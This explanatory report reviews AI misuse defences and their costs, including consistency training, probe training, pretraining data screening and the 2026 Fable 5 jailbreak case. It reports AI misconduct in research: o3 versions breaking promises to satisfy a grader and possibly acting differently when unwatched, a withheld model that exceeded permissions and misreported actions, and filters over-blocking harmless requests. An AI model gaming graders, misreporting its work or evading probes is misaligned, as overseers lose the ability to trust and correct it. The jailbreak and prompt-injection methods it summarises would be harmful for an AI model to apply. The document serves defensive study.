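Consistency training can target a model's answers or its activations. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared the two on five models that reason at length before answering. To match answers, they recorded the original model's response to a plain request and trained the model to give the same response to a disguised version of it. This can require these models to learn to reproduce thousands of tokens of reasoning.

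To match activations, they used only about six tokens, which mark the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ because the model has already read the request. Training reduces this penalty:

penalty = sum over all layers and shared tokens of (activation after the disguised request − original model's activation after the plain request)²

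If one activation is 0.8 after the plain request and 0.2 after the disguised one, it adds 0.36 to the penalty. As the penalty falls, the model's state at the start of its reply to the disguised request becomes nearly the same as its state after the plain request, which it usually refuses. Training each model took only about 100 pairs of requests, plus 100 harmless requests to limit side effects.

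Shah and colleagues then trained a separate language model to attack each version of each model, rewarding it for successful jailbreaks. The attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request, which counted as a success if any attempt worked. The last two columns give scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | After matching answers | After matching activations | MMLU, no defence | MMLU after matching activations |
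|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% | 70.1% |

This is much better evidence than a test with old jailbreaks, because the attackers practised on the defended models. But they were not very strong attackers, since each was a 7-billion-parameter model that had made roughly 1,800 practice attempts, and no human experts took part. With about 100 requests per model, zero successful attacks is consistent with a true success rate of up to 4%. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers who could use the model's weights, or whether the defence would survive further fine-tuning.

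The same method did much worse against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for someone else. Against models trained on activations, adaptive attackers still succeeded on 37% to 96% of tasks, depending on the model.

The loss of ability is a serious drawback because it gives every user worse answers, whereas a filter's false positive affects only the person whose request it blocks. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.9 points on MMLU, or nearly one in ten of the questions it had answered correctly. Answer matching gave that model the same protection and lowered its score by only 2.4 points. But when Shah and colleagues used answer matching against prompt injection, Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy on one set of ordinary tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7%.

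### Training against probes

Probes, the small classifiers that read activations, can also guide training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that would comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored the activations for harm, and training adjusted the weights to lower the score. A second term in the training objective kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones.

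With a fixed probe, the training penalty fell to zero but the answers stayed harmful. Both models remained above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rates how much harmful help an answer gives. The training had moved the activations to the harmless side of the probe's threshold without changing the behaviour, much as a spammer gets a message past a fixed filter while still advertising the same product. With a probe updated after every step, harmfulness fell substantially. The versions selected for further tests kept at least 95% of the original models' general ability.

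The resulting models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama treated "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other responses, especially from Mistral, were garbled text. Such responses prevent harm, but if the model mistakes a legitimate question for a harmful one, the user might not realise that it has declined to help.

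One advantage of training a model without refusals is that an attacker has none to remove. A standard method for removing refusals raised the harmfulness score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the probe-trained models by between −0.03 and +0.07. The probe-trained models also resisted two published jailbreaks well. However, the researchers say that their attacks were not adaptive, and they cite earlier work in which attackers got past similar defences by tailoring attacks to those defences. These results are therefore much weaker evidence of security than those of Shah and colleagues.

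In this experiment, new probes trained on the finished models could still distinguish harmful from harmless answers about as well as before. The fixed probes failed, which suggests that a developer who trains a model against a probe should not keep relying on that same probe as a filter.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training text

Wolf and colleagues' theorem about prompts that bring out rare behaviour does not apply to knowledge the model never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning certain biology by leaving it out of their pretraining text. They used fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon.

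The researchers' screening worked like the cascades that Anthropic later used on requests and answers. A program searched each document for a list of technical terms and approved about 92% of pretraining documents straight away. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In another, they used a classifier in the last stage of pretraining to keep harmless documents that the word search had flagged. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The task was also easier than spam filtering, because hardly anyone writes scientific papers to get past a classifier, although someone trying to poison the training data might.

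O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On questions where the model judged each possible answer without seeing the others, the screened models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology. The screened models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training. Attackers have consistently needed no more than several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

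Circuit breaking, one of those later safeguards, changes a model's activations on harmful material so that the model can no longer process it properly, while preserving its activations on harmless material. It did about as well as screening until the researchers fine-tuned the models. It then failed quickly, even when they used unrelated text from Wikipedia, so a company that adapted such a model to an innocent purpose could remove the protection by accident. The same fine-tuning did not improve the screened models' knowledge of the missing biology.

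Screened models could still use the missing facts when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the screened models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model. But a capable model could still help a novice understand or use it.

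Screening may also work only for certain kinds of harm. Other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, and the models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, from many sources, while precise technical facts come from a few documents. They tested only biology, and attack code would probably be much harder to remove because it depends on the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful to software developers.

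Screening is also the slowest to correct of the defences discussed here. If the developer finds that screening missed an important topic, reliably removing the model's knowledge of it requires pretraining another model. If screening removed too much, all users, including vaccine researchers, lose access to the missing knowledge. For a hosted model, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to the removed material through a separate database.

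### Open weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer use filters, watch for misuse, close accounts or recall the copies. A later fix protects only people who choose to install the new version, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one.

Refusal training gives little protection against an attacker who can fine-tune the model. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, and it then complied with 71% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Their intention-trained version complied with none, but they had mixed ten safe examples into the attacker's training data. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could require these examples, but someone with a private copy of the weights would leave them out. Yeo and colleagues also found that attackers with full access to the weights could still jailbreak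 the model on a significant share of requests. This damaged the model somewhat, reducing its score on one test of hazardous biology from 70.3% to 60.7%.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is more useful here than training it to refuse, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge instead of just removing a refusal. Doing so takes little computing. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and an attacker who could run a hundred steps could run thousands. Good training data may be harder to get. The collection used in the attack, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and it was deliberately less dangerous than what a real attacker would want. O'Brien and colleagues expect the need for such data to slow attackers, but nobody has measured how much data a real attack would require. Their models were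 also small and weak by current standards.

Attackers can also use open models to practise attacks on hosted ones. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) developed attacks on one open model and tried them on another, which stood in for a hosted model. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests. The researchers didn't need access to the second model's weights, and a hosted model's developer would not have seen them practising.

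### How the costs of attack and training grow

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much developers gain from using more computing for extra rounds of adversarial training, and how much attackers gain from using more to search for longer. For one task, spam classification, they tested language models with between 7.6 million and nearly 12 billion parameters.

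They calculated how much computing an attacker needed to get 2% of messages misclassified. At every model size, doubling the computing used for adversarial training less than doubled the amount the attacker needed. If, for example, the attacker's computing had to grow with the square root of the defender's, a defender who used 100 times as much would make the attacker need only ten times as much.

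Before adversarial training, a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. During adversarial training, larger models learned more from each example, but each example took more computing to learn from. The attacker's advantage shrank as the adversarially trained models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues well beyond the sizes they tested.

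The comparison also depends on how often each side has to repeat its work. A developer runs a round of adversarial training once, while the attackers in this experiment had to search separately for every message. A spammer with a million different messages would therefore need a million searches, but someone who wants one answer from a language model would need only one.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation attacks required at successive stages in the training of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They allowed ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average computation needed to succeed on half the requests, in trillions of arithmetic operations per request.

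| Stage of training | Prewritten attacks | PAIR | Attack using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| After learning from example answers | 52.4 | Never reached half | Never reached half |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

Training on example answers made the model much harder to attack, but later stages reversed part of that gain. Prewritten attacks succeeded on 50% of requests within ten attempts after the training on example answers, and on 90% after the last stage. Developers usually release the final version, so a safety test partway through training can be misleading.

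Training aimed directly at safety also had mixed effects. A version of Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety made PAIR about 40% more expensive and prewritten attacks about 15% more expensive. But the success rate of the attack using the weights rose from 36% to 67%, which a developer who had tested only PAIR would have missed.

The attacks took very little computing time in absolute terms. Trying prewritten attacks or PAIR on all 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour on one graphics processor, or about 9 to 18 seconds per request. Even a fivefold increase would not deter anyone. However, these were small models without filters, and FAR.AI's far higher estimates for the best-defended hosted models suggest that combining defences can increase the effort required much further.

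### Models that learn to please the grader

A model trained on scores from people or automated graders may learn the behaviour the developer wants, or it may learn to produce whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its answers are the same in either case as long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that had not included safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

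| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on the grader's supposed preferences. In 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed these preferences over those of users or developers as training went on. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model OpenAI released.

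More training may not solve the problem. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks, so training has nothing to correct. If the developer penalises bad behaviour, the model may learn only that graders check for that behaviour in that setting. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could do well on safety tests but behave differently when it predicts that nobody is checking.

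The experiments did not include harmful requests, but refusals could have the same weakness. A model that refuses because it expects a grader to approve of the refusal might comply when a prompt leads it to expect something else. An output filter has an advantage here because it judges the answer regardless of the model's reason for writing it. The filter is only a partial remedy, though, because a model could also learn to write answers that satisfy it.

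### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can withhold a model that performs poorly in tests before release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

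Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its permissions and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave these results as the reason for the decision. The results concern the model's behavior on ordinary tasks, so they are not evidence about how easily an attacker could jailbreak it.

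The case shows that a newer model can be worse in ways that matter for safety, and that testing can reveal this in time. Withholding the model kept the problem from users but did not correct the training that caused it. It also meant giving up, at least for a time, whatever improvements the model offered, which is a much greater loss than having to replace a faulty filter.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company under more commercial pressure might have released a model with the same results. If it had also published the weights, it could not have withdrawn the model.

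## A deployed filter under attack: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline three days after releasing it, retrained one of the classifiers around it, and brought the model back less than three weeks later. Most of the technical evidence about the repair comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in showing that it worked. Reporters also spoke to government officials and to an outside expert who had read the report that led to the suspension.

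### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, and both use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure.

Fable 5 was open to everyone, so its classifiers had a broad scope. They screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

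Fable 5 did well in most tests before launch. Outsiders working for rewards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. A partner organisation sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plain and disguised with 30 published jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them, but published techniques are a weak test.

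Anthropic wrote at the time that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. It also began keeping all traffic to the model for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

### The safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers block clearly dangerous cybersecurity requests, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as a request to look for flaws in a program, which either a defender or an intruder might make. Finally, they block some requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin.

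The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks as well as against ordinary mistakes. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and the dangerous ones score 60 or more. If it blocks everything from 60 up, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 10 points will let through a dangerous request that scored 65. If it blocks everything from 30 up, the same jailbreak lets through only requests that scored between 30 and 40, which are probably harmless. The attacker would have to lower the dangerous request's score by more than 35 points to get it through.

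Anthropic therefore sorts jailbreaks by severity. Minor ones reach only into the margin or sometimes into ambiguous requests, narrow harmful ones unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones are the most serious. At the end of June, Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

### What the margin cost users and evaluators

The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model. Fable 5 was answering the question itself by the time Understanding AI published *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* that week. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

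Users objected more strongly to a restriction that they could not see. Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to give weaker answers, without telling users, when they asked for help developing leading AI models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers complained they could no longer tell whether an answer was the model's best, and that Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Hiding a restriction deprives attackers of feedback, as it did when Gmail's engineers hid their filter's scores, but here it also misled honest users about the quality of their answers.

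The safeguards also made the model hard to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the problems several testing organisations had. When Artificial Analysis ran its main index on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks. Fable 5 refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days.

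The filter's effect on average scores could look very small. On the overall index of another tester, Vals AI, Fable 5 scored 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. The classifiers must therefore have kept Fable 5 from answering at least 37% of those questions, none of which came from an attacker. Although the filter affected fewer than 5% of sessions, a biologist's experience of it would have been very different from an accountant's.

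*Claude's Benchmark Problems* also points out that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so scores that include them may soon be out of date. Tests of how well the safeguards resist attack may soon be out of date for the same reason.

### The suspension on 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Its researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

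Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to do so. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the United States had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model in wide public use.

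The two sides described the day differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. James (2026) also reported this in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Anthropic said that the government had not told it the specific national security concern. But in both accounts, Amodei or his staff argued that the bypass was narrow, so the company evidently knew roughly what the complaint was and did not think it justified a shutdown.

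### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

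Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and agreed. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, and that AI models have to be able to help defenders in this way. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but by 15 June Infosecurity Magazine was reporting that other cybersecurity experts also wanted the government to lift the ban.

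Officials were more concerned about what else users might get from the model by bypassing its guardrails. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos. The US National Security Agency concluded that users could get round the safeguards on the model's sensitive abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not fully answer this concern, because it covers only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Somebody else might have taken the technique further, though none of the published accounts describes anyone doing so.

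*白宫向Anthropic摊牌* ("The White House confronts Anthropic"), by 张 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that on 18 June officials said Anthropic had to fix the problem and stop arguing that they had exaggerated the risk. They also wanted the company to look for jailbreaks in all its leading models and report them, because government testers lacked the staff to follow every one. The article describes the aim as "zero jailbreaks" and reports that independent security experts increasingly thought this impossible, since skilled users or future models would eventually get past any guardrail.

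The experts have the better evidence, because the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Officials also had a reasonable point. A company that says perfection is impossible still has to decide which flaws to fix, and this company at first chose not to act on one the government considered dangerous.

### The repair and the return on 1 July

Anthropic worked with Amazon and the government to train an improved classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. On 30 June it announced that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model's information would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the export controls that day, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that some US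 organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure had received approval to use Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they found both "extraordinarily strong". The Miami Herald reports that CAISI approved the new safeguards before the controls ended, and quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The government therefore accepted a good defence against one known technique, although its officials had seemed to ask for much more.

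The 99% figure applies only to that technique. Like Lowd and Meek's test of retrained spam filters, this test did not include an attacker looking for new techniques.

The repair made the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so outsiders cannot calculate how many programmers lost access to the stronger model for each bypass the classifier stopped.

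The dates show that a developer can retrain a classifier, have government researchers test it and return a model to the public in under three weeks. The training may have taken much less time, because those weeks included negotiations and a joint review of Amazon's report. But Anthropic's situation was unusual because it was earning nothing from its most capable public model, which gave it a strong reason to hurry, and nobody could exploit the bypass in the meantime. A developer that kept selling the model during the repair would have less reason to hurry, and its users would remain exposed.

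The case also does not show how retraining the main model would have fared, since Anthropic did not report trying it. More refusal training might have reduced false positives in coding, if the model judged a programmer's purpose better than a small classifier could. It might also have made the model worse at other work, as activation matching did in experiments by Shah and colleagues. The defenders who used Mythos 5 needed the skills that the safeguards restrict, so retraining would have forced Anthropic to maintain two versions of the weights or make Mythos 5 more reluctant as well.

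### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a severity scale with four criteria, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts' work |
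| Breadth | It helps only with narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

Amazon's bypass shows why agreement might still be difficult. It would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests were right. But Anthropic officials had described the bypass to the government as relatively simple, which suggests higher scores for ease of weaponisation and perhaps for discoverability. The June proposal did not explain how to combine the four scores, so a company and a government could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

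Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also set up a reward programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks and a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These measures can shorten the time between a report and a repair, but they depend on somebody reporting the jailbreak.

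### The biology update on 7 August

Fable 5's biology filter had the opposite problem of blocking too much. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because building a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then consulted internal and external experts, added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the classifier's constitution, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

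Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, help students, and support doctors with clinical tasks. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

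Requests on these subjects are hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones because the same work can serve both purposes. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of a snake's venom that make its victims' blood pressure collapse. An attacker can describe a dangerous project as research of this kind, and a classifier whose only input is the conversation cannot verify the description.

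Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no false-negative rate. That rate cannot be inferred from the 85% reduction in diversions. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests, 20 of them harmful, and the new one diverts 150. The reduction is 85% whether those 150 include all 20 harmful requests or only 12 of them. Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, in which case false positives could fall without any rise in false negatives. Raising the threshold would also have reduced diversions, but the classifier would then have missed more harmful requests.

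### Looking for misuse that nobody reports

Amazon told the government about the bypass it found, but a criminal would keep such a bypass secret. The June repair therefore doesn't show how long Anthropic would take to notice a bypass on its own, or how many others existed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, only one of which, a case of distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is mildly encouraging, but the general public had Fable 5 for only about two of those nine months, the company selected the most notable cases, and it could describe only the misuse it had noticed.

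A filter can also fail because traffic never passes through it. From May 2025 to April 2026, before Fable 5 existed, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The gap lasted eleven months, far longer than the repair in June, and red-teaming the classifiers would not have revealed it.

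In October 2026 Anthropic described a method called self-assessment, which it had been using since June to look for misuse in the background. After each reply, the system gives the model a short instruction to assess the conversation. The model records whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether the model refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Because the model has already processed the conversation, it only has to read the instruction and write a few more tokens. This adds less than 2% to the computation, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

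*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the method on Fable 5 at a false-positive rate of 1%. The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Misuse that both systems missed does not count against these results, because the stronger classifier's labels were the reference.

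If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, self-assessment with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 780 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones in every million. Anthropic therefore groups flags by organisation each night and passes accounts with several serious flags to its safety team, according to 凤凰网. This makes false alarms much easier to manage, because a customer with 100 harmless conversations would get about one flag on average, compared with about 78 for a customer with 100 harmful ones.

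Self-assessment did poorly when researchers used it to block conversations immediately, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could see what triggered a block and try again, like the spammers who tested messages on their own accounts. When self-assessment runs in the background, attackers get no such feedback, but they have already received the answer by the time anyone reviews it. The delay matters less for misuse that continues for weeks. In one investigation, self-assessment found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. In September, it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude to automate investment scams.

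Self-assessment may also detect kinds of misuse that a narrower classifier would miss. When researchers left examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of its training, it still detected those categories almost as well. Detection also improved with model capability, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that gets the model to help may also get it to rate the conversation as harmless. A separate classifier captures less of the context but has not already complied with the request. O'Shei expects companies to use both, with self-assessment to detect subtle misuse over many turns and separate controls to set limits the model cannot override.

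## A worked comparison of cost, delay and exposure

The June 2026 repair of Fable 5's classifier took 18 days, and Anthropic has published how much traffic its filters stop and how much compute they use. With some assumptions, these figures allow a rough comparison between a filter and a training-time control. Most of the inputs below are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the formulas also work with other values.

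| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time to bypass, for either defence | 60 days | Assumed |
| Time to respond, filter | 18 days | Fable 5 repair |
| Time to respond, training | 90 days | Assumed |
| Exchanges per day | 10 million | Assumed |
| Harmful exchanges per day | 10 | Assumed |
| False-positive rate of the filter | 0.05% or 0.38% | Anthropic's newer and older filters |
| Filter's computing, as a share of the language model's | 1% or 23.7% | Anthropic's newer and older filters |
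| Computing cost of one exchange | 1 cent | Assumed |
| Cost of retraining the filter once | $500,000 | Assumed |
| Cost of one training revision, with testing | $10 million | Assumed |
| Cost to a user of one mistaken block | $5 | Assumed |

### How much of the time each defence is open

Let B be the time to bypass and T the time to respond, both in days. If attackers start again after each repair, the defence holds for B days, stays open for T days, and then the cycle repeats:

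share of time open = T ÷ (T + B)

The filter is open to attack for 18 ÷ 78 of the time (23%), or 84 days a year. The training-time control is open to attack for 90 ÷ 150 of the time (60%), or 219 days a year.

Only the ratio of T to B matters. A control that takes five times as long to repair must therefore last five times as long to do equally well, so the training-time control would have to hold for 300 days to match the filter's 23%. For the same reason, halving the time to respond helps as much as doubling the time to bypass.

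Fable 5 was offline for all 18 days from the government's directive to Anthropic's announcement of the fix, a period that included negotiations. On these numbers, a developer that suspended its model during every repair would have it offline 23% of the time.

The 90 days for training is a guess, because companies publish little about how long they take to retrain and retest a language model after a jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that retrains both its language model and its classifiers on new jailbreaks every 24 hours. If a real developer could do that and each repair worked, each defence would be open 1.6% of the time. The filter's advantage in this comparison comes entirely from assuming that it is quicker to repair.

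Sixty days may be too long an estimate of the time to bypass. Four participants found jailbreaks of Anthropic's older filter design that drew detailed answers to every test question, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives their average discovery time as 27 hours. The one such jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. For someone working eight hours a day, these times are about 3.4 and 12.5 days. If each repair took 18 days, the defences would be open 84% and 59% of the time, respectively. Most participants never found such a jailbreak, so a typical attacker would need longer, but one successful attacker can share the method with everyone else. If a filter lasts 12.5 days, the developer would have to repair it in under four days to keep it open only 23% of the time.

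### Why almost every block is a mistake

At 10 million exchanges a day, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.05% blocks 5,000 harmless exchanges, and one with a rate of 0.38% blocks 38,000. If ten exchanges are harmful and the filter catches them all, one block in 501 is correct at the lower rate and one in 3,801 at the higher. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only one harmless exchange in a million, which is 1/500 of the lower rate.

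This result depends on how rare harmful requests are. With 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, one block in six would be correct at the lower rate.

A filter can still be useful when nearly all its blocks are mistakes, especially if a weaker model answers the blocked requests. But a single block is very poor evidence against a user. If each block came from a different account, a developer that closed accounts after one block would close 500 innocent accounts for every harmful one. Checking 5,000 blocks a day by hand, at an assumed two minutes each, would take about 21 full-time reviewers, and checking 38,000 would take about 158.

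Training has false positives too, and it can make ordinary answers worse, as activation matching did. If a revision noticeably worsened one answer in 1,000, it would affect 10,000 exchanges a day, twice as many as the better filter wrongly blocks.

### Where the costs cross

The cost of a filter grows with traffic, while the cost of training depends mainly on the number of revisions:

yearly cost of filter = share of computing × yearly cost of running the language model + number of retrainings × $500,000

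yearly cost of training = number of revisions × $10 million

The cycles above imply about 4.7 filter retrainings a year, costing $2.3 million, and about 2.4 training revisions, costing $24 million.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion in 2025 on computing to serve customers. A filter using 1% as much computing would have cost $27 million that year, and one using 23.7% would have cost $640 million.

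These costs have grown quickly. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which an estimated less than a third went to serving customers. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. If a third of that served customers, a 1% filter would have cost about $33 million in three months, more than in all of 2025.

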